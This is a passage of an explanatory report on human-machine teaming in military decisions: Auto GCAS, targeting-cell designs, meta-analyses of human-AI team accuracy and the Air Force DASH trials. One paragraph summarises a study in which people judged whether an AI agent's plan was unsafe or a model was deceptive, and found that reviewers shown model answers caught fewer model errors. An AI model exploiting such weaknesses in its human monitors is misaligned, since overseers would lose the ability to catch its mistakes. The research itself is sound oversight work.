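The mixed pair of a person and a program does best, although the program is no better overall than a person. In the last row, the person has started treating the absence of a warning as approval and catches only 30% of the context errors, so the pair does worse than two people would. The pair would also lose its advantage if both checks relied on the same wrong record, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

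A joint system also produces more false alarms. If each checker wrongly refuses 4% of 950 correct recommendations, and either can stop a strike, together they will stop about 74, compared with 38 for one checker.

### From supervision to shared agency

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) argues that control should come from people and machines acting together, rather than from a person supervising a machine. People who only monitor a machine get out of practice, as Bainbridge argued, and organisations often respond to their mistakes by automating more, which gives people even less practice.

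Tsamados and colleagues think this problem is worse with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These models work too fast for a person to follow, can behave unpredictably and are poor at recognising what they cannot do. Supervision also provides only "negative control", where a person steps in when something has gone wrong. Teaming is meant to add "positive control", where people contribute to the work throughout.

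The paper lists four requirements for such a team. People and machines need a shared understanding of the task, each other's roles and each other's limits. They need ways to communicate, including about malfunctions and low confidence. The machine has to be able to commit to a course of action, so that a departure from it is a warning sign. The team also needs conventions, which usually develop through repeated work together.

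The criticism of supervision is well supported, but the evidence for teaming is much weaker. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments on human–machine teams, most of which used short simulations and computer games, and they acknowledge that researchers lack clear measures of whether a team behaves legally. They also consider a shared picture the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, so the same models that make supervision inadequate also make teaming difficult. Models reason and plan much better than they did in 2024, but their behaviour in unfamiliar situations is still not easy to predict. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that AI may be too risky for some tasks, even with human control.

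Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry, have tried to turn human-machine teaming into specific designs. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) object that supervision gives people "the dull and time-consuming task of acting as a failsafe". In their designs, people make every moral decision, meaning one that affects values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines do the other work and carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

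That boundary is hard to draw. A guided torpedo only carries out its crew's decision, but an unmanned vessel told to neutralise any "threat" has to interpret the word. Timing matters too, because people have more time to think when they decide in advance but know more about the situation when they decide on the spot. The TNO researchers would usually have people make as many decisions as possible beforehand and adjust them later.

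Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, set out five patterns of control and what each demands of people:

| Pattern | What people do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs the machine as events happen | An accurate picture of the situation and a reliable link |
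| Distributed real-time | Several people share that work, as a Reaper drone's crew does | A complete picture between them |
| Prior | Someone gives precise instructions in advance | The ability to foresee every morally important situation |
| Goal-based | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals |
| Teaming | People and machines work together and coordinate when necessary | Justified trust, built up over time, and readiness to step in |

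Prior control is easy to lose. In one of the paper's examples, a person plans a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings, but the drone meets a funeral procession that the plan did not cover. Teaming could handle surprises like this, because the drone and its operator would coordinate when something changed. But the paper describes control through teaming as "not yet feasible", and recommends the more complex patterns only where there is a compelling reason. An armed force can therefore build particular checks into simpler arrangements without waiting for a true machine teammate, as the US Air Force has done with its fighters.

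### A machine as the pilot's failsafe

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Such collisions usually happen when the aircraft is working properly but the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, ground collisions have caused about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

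Most fighter aircraft used to rely on warnings to help pilots avoid hitting the ground. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that a large further drop in accidents would require a system that also flies the aircraft out of danger, because a warning works only if the pilot acts on it.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from an open-source effort to build similar software, explains how one part of the software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the height of the ground in an onboard terrain database. Another part takes over the controls if a collision is imminent. On the F-16, according to Air Force Reserve Command, recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until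 it is clear of the ground.

A rough calculation shows why the system does not wait for the pilot's approval. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres a second, takes one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 G. It falls 100 metres during the roll and about 130 more before it stops descending, so it must start recovering about 230 metres above flat ground. Without recovery, it would hit the ground 2.3 seconds later. Waiting one second for approval would use up 100 of the metres it needs.

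Defence Blog reports that the pilot can still override the system. A pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is level could therefore cancel a correct recovery. The Air Force also tested a function that lets the pilot start an automatic recovery, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This would help a pilot who is disoriented and knows it.

The designers ranked three priorities, and avoiding the ground came last:

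1. Do no harm. If the software cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, for example, it switches itself off rather than risk steering the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere, or "do not impede". The system stays inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

This order makes sense because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them, and then they lose the protection. An unnecessary pull-up can also disorient a pilot. Engineers therefore worked hard to reduce false activations. They carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, then adjusted the path predictions, the height margins and the recovery itself.

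The Air Force has used Auto GCAS since 2014. It has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, from a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an earlier total. One of the pilots saved was unconscious, and Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes the rescue from cockpit video. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, Israel is buying it for its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more aircraft types.

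AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into the ground. If such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The undated FAA VAIL Project guide reports no such crash in more than eight years of F-16 service. But Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, the second-largest category of accidents. It also depends on GPS and its terrain database, so it presumably cannot avoid a new mast that nobody has added to the database. And because it switches itself off when its sensor data may be unreliable, it may be unavailable in some of the emergencies when a pilot most needs it.

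### Four designs for a targeting cell

A cell that plans strikes could also use a check that works separately from the person being checked. Suppose an analyst proposes a strike on a building recorded as an arms store.

In a design where the software checks the analyst, the analyst first records the target, the reasons for choosing it and the sources. Software that played no part in choosing the target then searches for evidence against it, such as a newer image, a public map or a record that nobody has updated for years. It shows the specific conflict, for example a playground beside the supposed arms store, instead of a general risk score. The strike stays on hold until the analyst resolves the conflict with new evidence, and another officer sees every objection that the analyst dismisses. The flags added to Maven after Minab do part of this. In a similar TNO pattern, the software detects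 that a situation is morally sensitive but leaves the decision to a person. This design would be suited to catching the mistake at Minab, provided that at least one of the software's sources was not copied from the target database.

A second design has the person judge before seeing the machine's answer. The analyst looks at the unlabelled imagery and records a judgement, with "cannot tell" as an option. The screen then shows the software's answer. If the two disagree, the case goes to someone else, because otherwise the analyst may defer to the software, as some of the medical experts did in the tumour study.

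Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the analyst 80%, that they err independently, and that the only question is whether a building is military. They will both be right in 72% of cases, both wrong in 2%, and disagree in the other 26%. When they agree, they are wrong 2.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the software alone. But on a list of 1,000 buildings, someone has to re-examine 260. Commanders who want the lower error rate have to provide people for that work or accept a shorter list. The disagreement rate is also worth tracking, because a fall from 26% to 3% with no improvement in accuracy would probably mean that analysts had found a way to copy the software.

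Tasks can also move between people and machines as workload changes. Before an operation, the commander decides which tasks may move and which must stay with a person. When an operator has too many aircraft to follow, software takes over routine work such as checking transponder codes. Before handing a task back, the software shows the operator what has changed and waits for them to confirm that they are ready. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against suddenly handing a person a difficult decision, as when a self-driving car leaves its driver to deal with a dangerous situation.

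This arrangement risks moving the decision to fire to the machine when the sky is busiest, which is also when friendly aircraft are hardest to identify. It would be safer to give the machine the surrounding tasks and leave the operator more time for that decision. Eight soldiers who tried a simulated mission with robot dogs at TNO wanted meaningful control, but some did not want to approve many of the robots' actions to get it. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Taking work off people therefore helps only if they can still follow what the machine is doing.

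Finally, the system needs a safe way to stop when neither the person nor the software can identify the target with enough confidence. The commander has to choose the default beforehand. For the arms store, the cell postpones the strike and collects more evidence. For an apparent missile seconds from a base, holding fire may kill people, so the commander might allow the gun to fire, but only within a sector closed to friendly aircraft. The software may report high confidence in a wrong identification, and then the system won't stop. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded work on systems that can report how likely they are to succeed under particular conditions. Until such reports prove reliable, conditions that testers can measure, such as a lost sensor or an old record, are a better trigger for stopping than the software's own confidence.

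### What carries over from aircraft to targeting

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy goal. A pilot almost never wants to hit the ground, so the software can override the pilot's inputs and still serve the pilot's purpose. But officers may disagree in good faith about whether a building is a military target or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Software that blocked a strike on those grounds would impose one answer to a disputed question. Software could still enforce a decision that people had already made, such as a ban on attacking anything on the no-strike list.

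The no-strike list is much less reliable than a terrain database, because a barracks can become a school within a year, while a hill will still be there. An automatic block based on the list would not have protected the school in Minab if the school was missing from the list.

Feedback on strikes is also worse. A pilot can report a false activation within the hour, and engineers can examine the flight data. After a recovery, they can judge whether the aircraft would have crashed. But a strike on the wrong building may look like a success for months. Engineers also cannot practise on real targets 2,000 times, so they must rely on simulations and planted errors.

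Auto GCAS only has to avoid the ground, but targeting software faces an enemy who can hide weapons in a civilian lorry, send false signals or learn what makes the software hold fire. If a red cross on a roof always stopped an attack, some fighters would paint one on theirs. The Air Force is already extending the idea behind Auto GCAS to enemy missiles. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project to have AI steer fighters away from surface-to-air missiles, and AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that an experimental jet evaded a simulated missile. This is an easier problem than targeting because the pilot wants to survive and the software is designed for the same purpose, but an enemy can redesign a missile to exploit a predictable escape.

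The timing should also differ. Auto GCAS acts only at the last moment because the pilot will usually recover without help. Checking a building takes hours, so a targeting check should start as soon as someone proposes the strike.

The rule against interfering applies better to targeting. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. Only nine of its roughly 59 flags will be correct, and analysts may learn to dismiss them. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% leaves about 19 flags, nearly half of them correct. A cell planning strikes days ahead can tolerate more false flags than a pilot can tolerate false pull-ups, because most false flags only cause delay. But a commander under pressure to produce targets may switch off a slow check for the same reason a pilot switches off an irritating one.

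### Does "teammate" hide who is responsible?

Calling a machine a teammate suggests that it shares responsibility for the result, which it cannot do. Software can block an action, much as a soldier can refuse an unlawful order, but only the soldier can explain the decision to a court or go to prison for a crime. An officer who says "the team selected the target" may therefore be leaving out the only people who can answer for the choice.

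Researchers who favour teaming provide some of the strongest support for this objection. In the 2025 paper on control patterns, van Diggelen and colleagues write that responsibility becomes harder to assign as the people and machines in control become more numerous and varied, and that indirect control gives people more opportunity to evade responsibility. Teaming increases the number and variety of people and machines in control, and it makes control more indirect.

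The military also uses the term "human-machine teaming" loosely. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, applies it to an exercise in which two fighter pilots each controlled two drones. "Control" is a clearer word for this, because the pilots were in command of the drones. Tsamados and colleagues would reserve the term for machines that can adapt and take on changing roles, though even such a machine cannot be put on trial.

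Tsamados and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that people feel less responsible when automation leaves them little to do. If so, keeping people actively involved could strengthen their sense of responsibility, whatever the machine is called. Delegation, the model Hepworth and colleagues use, need not hide responsibility either, since a commander is still answerable for what was delegated and to whom.

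The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid the word in orders, contracts and investigations, but a weak argument against building joint systems. Supervisory control can hide responsibility just as well, by making the operator a moral crumple zone. A machine can also check people without anyone thinking of it as a colleague, as Auto GCAS does.

A joint system needs a more detailed record of who is responsible for what. For the arms store, the record should name the analyst who proposed it as a target, the official who set the threshold for flags, the engineer who approved the software's data sources, and the officer who could dismiss an objection. If the building turns out to be a clinic, investigators can find out whether the software missed the evidence, someone had disconnected the source that contained it, or an officer saw the warning and went ahead.

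## Trials of human–machine teams

A record of who was responsible for the strike on the arms store would not show whether the analyst and the software made fewer mistakes together than either would have made alone. The person and program in the invented targeting cell did best as a pair partly because the table counts every error that either of them catches as corrected. Real pairs often do worse, because people reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

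### A harder test than beating people alone

Suppose analysts have to label 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian. Working alone, they get 700 right, while a software classifier alone gets 900 right. When the analysts see the software's labels and make the final choice, they get 850 right. The supplier can truthfully advertise that its software halves the analysts' errors, from 300 to 150. But the software alone would have made only 100 errors, so giving the analysts the final choice added 50. They might have corrected 30 of its mistakes and overruled 80 of its correct labels.

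Researchers call it "augmentation" when a human–machine team does better than people alone, and "synergy" when it does better than either partner alone. A study that never tests the software by itself can show only augmentation. The test for synergy is slightly unfair to the team, because experimenters learn which partner was better by marking the answers afterwards, while a commander has to choose between them in advance. It is still the right test for the claim that people and machines do best when they check each other.

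In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

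The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does when labelling a vehicle. In these tasks, the combination scored 0.27 below the better partner. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it scored 0.19 above the better partner, but that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

It mattered even more which partner was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One experiment shows both patterns, with the same interface and equally accurate software:

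| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, this would also explain why the West Point cadets, who were better at recognising aircraft than the public, followed bad advice less often.

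### Results with newer models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used software that sorts items into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss compared with the better partner working alone, which gave some reason to expect better results later.

Generative AI has not brought that improvement so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI by itself, and in those the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments. AI agents found the papers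 and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the data may be wrong.

Human–AI teams did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for designs that divide the work, but the experiments that divided tasks may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

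*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to a reviewer's. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3%. The people and the model often erred on different items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so a person can contribute something that a second model would not.

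People lost much of that advantage when they saw the model's work. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but those who saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason, were right only 20.6% of the time. On the items Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the model's answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so reporting only the total would have hidden the loss of more than two-fifths of the useful corrections. The comparison was not randomised, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

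Shi and colleagues tested rules for automatically choosing between the person's answer and the model's. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem with the model GPT-5-mini. The best human–AI combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. On questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and may have been due to chance. Both studies recruited their participants online, and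 trained analysts might catch more errors.

Some human–machine teams achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with the help of a language model and a standard ordering algorithm. They outscored both the person working with only the algorithm and the language model working with only the algorithm, beating the better of the two by about 10%. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that combining the best human forecaster of start-ups' success with the best model did no better than the model alone. That experiment merged finished forecasts, so it did not test whether the forecaster and the model would have done better by working together. An armed force cannot assume synergy from either result and would have to test for it in its own work.

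### The Air Force's planning experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested such teams in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers spend about two weeks per trial building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Each of the first three trials covered one kind of decision.

Most of the results come from the Air Force's public affairs staff. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first trial, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) covers the third. The figures for the second come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than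 humans can* (2025).

| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable against something detected | Match weapons to targets | Draft courses of action for a battle |
| Software teams | Four companies and one military team | Six companies and one military team | Six companies and one military team |
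| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the software | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
| Quality | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's, though some plans would not have worked | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |

In DASH 1, battle managers ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Since they used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

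The volume of output was a problem in DASH 2. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a person spending 30 seconds on each solution would need 50 hours to check them all.

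Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the errors were subtle and that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. A tired reviewer could easily miss such an error.

The 97% in DASH 3 needs the most careful interpretation because it belongs to the best of several tools, whose developers had tidied the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form the software could use. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages of new material and an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training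 and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

DASH 3's main result also compares software with people, although the series is about teams. It does not show whether the officers' edits made the plans better or worse. The 2024 meta-analysis gives reason to expect either, because people tended to worsen the results of a much stronger partner, but teams did better on creation tasks, which drafting a plan resembles. The Air Force could find out by scoring each plan before and after the officers edit it.

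In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three tasks in one experiment, called MASH. One captain said that a crew could complete five or six assignments in the time one used to take (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). Ohlund told reporters that the data analysis was still going on (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Errors accumulate when tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, err independently, and nobody corrects their errors in between, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the chain is right about 73% of the time.

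A later DASH added changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for how many plans were valid.

The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected the data on operators' performance and workload. The laboratory also helped lead the later experiments and built the software that links the companies' tools, so it was partly assessing its own work. The published results omit how many plans were scored and who judged them valid.

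Those results do not cover how the software handles false information from an enemy, how much harm the plans would do to civilians, or how well a crew performs at the end of a long shift. A tactically valid plan can still be unlawful, for example if it sends a suitable weapon against a building full of civilians. Organisers also added the weather by hand in DASH 3.

Claims about Maven have a similar gap. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The smaller staff also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a building is a school.

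### When the software is better than its reviewer

One objection to human review is that it will do more harm as machines improve, and the arithmetic supports this. The hypothetical reviewer who caught 60% of 50 errors and wrongly refused 4% of 950 good recommendations would stop 30 bad strikes and 38 good ones, lowering overall accuracy from 95% to 94.2%. The next table shows results for the same reviewer when only the software changes.

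| Software's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 | Good recommendations refused | How many times worse an error must be than a wrong refusal for review to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 30 | 38 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 6 | 40 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 40 | 67 |

Human review of a strike planned days ahead could be worth keeping even if the software were 99.9% accurate, because a wrong refusal usually causes only delay. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that in medicine and bail decisions, a person who prevents rare but terrible errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. In air defence, where wrongly holding fire can be as deadly as wrongly firing, the same reviewer would start to do harm well before the software reached 99% accuracy.

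The table rests on generous assumptions about both the reviewer and the software. It assumes that the reviewer still catches 60% of errors when errors become rare, and that the software is as accurate in use as it was in testing. If the enemy changes its vehicles or the database goes out of date, software that was more accurate than the reviewer may become less accurate within months. Human involvement is most useful then, provided that somebody notices the change.

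An armed force can also reduce the harm from review while keeping the reviewer. If refused recommendations go to a second person with fresh evidence, and that person restores nine in ten of the good ones, only about four of the 38 good recommendations are lost. The second person must also avoid restoring the bad ones, and the extra review takes time that an air-defence crew does not have.

### What accuracy cannot settle

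Even if software alone clearly performed better, that would weaken only the case for using a person as a failsafe, not the legal and moral reasons for having a human decide. Every experiment described here also needed known correct answers to score the results. Testers can establish whether a vehicle was a tank, but they have no such answer for whether destroying it was worth the lives of three bystanders.

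If the law or a government's policy requires a person to decide, software alone is not an option, and Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that people alone are then a suitable comparison. Comparing the team with software alone is still useful because it shows how many errors the requirement adds. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, giving analysts the final say led to 50 more misidentifications, and some of those could be civilians' lorries. A government may decide that human responsibility justifies the extra errors, but it should not describe the arrangement as a safety measure.

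Dividing the decision can often reduce the accuracy lost when people overrule the software. The software's label could stand unless the analyst has evidence that the software lacked, while an officer decides whether to attack. People would then spend less time second-guessing identifications that the software makes better, and more time on whether to attack, which has no known correct answer to check against.

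### What a convincing trial would measure

A convincing trial would assign crews at random to work with or without the software, and would also run the software alone on the same cases. People outside the programme would score the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Before the trial, the armed force would state how much worse it considers a wrong strike than a wrong refusal, so that it could not afterwards choose the weighting that favoured the software.

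The trial should report separately the share of the software's errors that crews catch and the share of its correct advice that they reject. Shi and colleagues' results show that the first share can fall sharply while the total stays steady. Measuring the catch rate takes a lot of data. If software is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 recommendations will contain about ten errors, and a crew that catches six of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 errors, or 9,000 recommendations, and more if some crews are much better than others. Testers could plant extra errors to save time, but crews that meet errors often may stay more alert than they would in service.

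Some of the false data should come from a simulated enemy, such as decoys and fake signals, and some from the force's own records, such as a database entry that lists a clinic as a barracks. Testers should publish the share of each kind of error that crews catch, because a crew that catches most misread images but none of the bad records would have passed DASH and still hit the school in Minab. The test cases should include civilians whom an attack would harm. Crews should work full shifts for several weeks, and testers should compare their performance in the first hour and the last.

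Finally, trials should include software failures. Testers can shut the software down suddenly to see whether people can still do the job, and compare their work with that of crews who never had the tool. For a harder test, they could lower the software's accuracy from 97% to 70% without announcing it, then record how long the crew takes to notice and how many bad plans it approves in the meantime. In the Air Force's first DASH, people worked without the software and then with it. A third phase, in which crews lose the software after weeks of relying on it, would show how much of their own skill they had kept.
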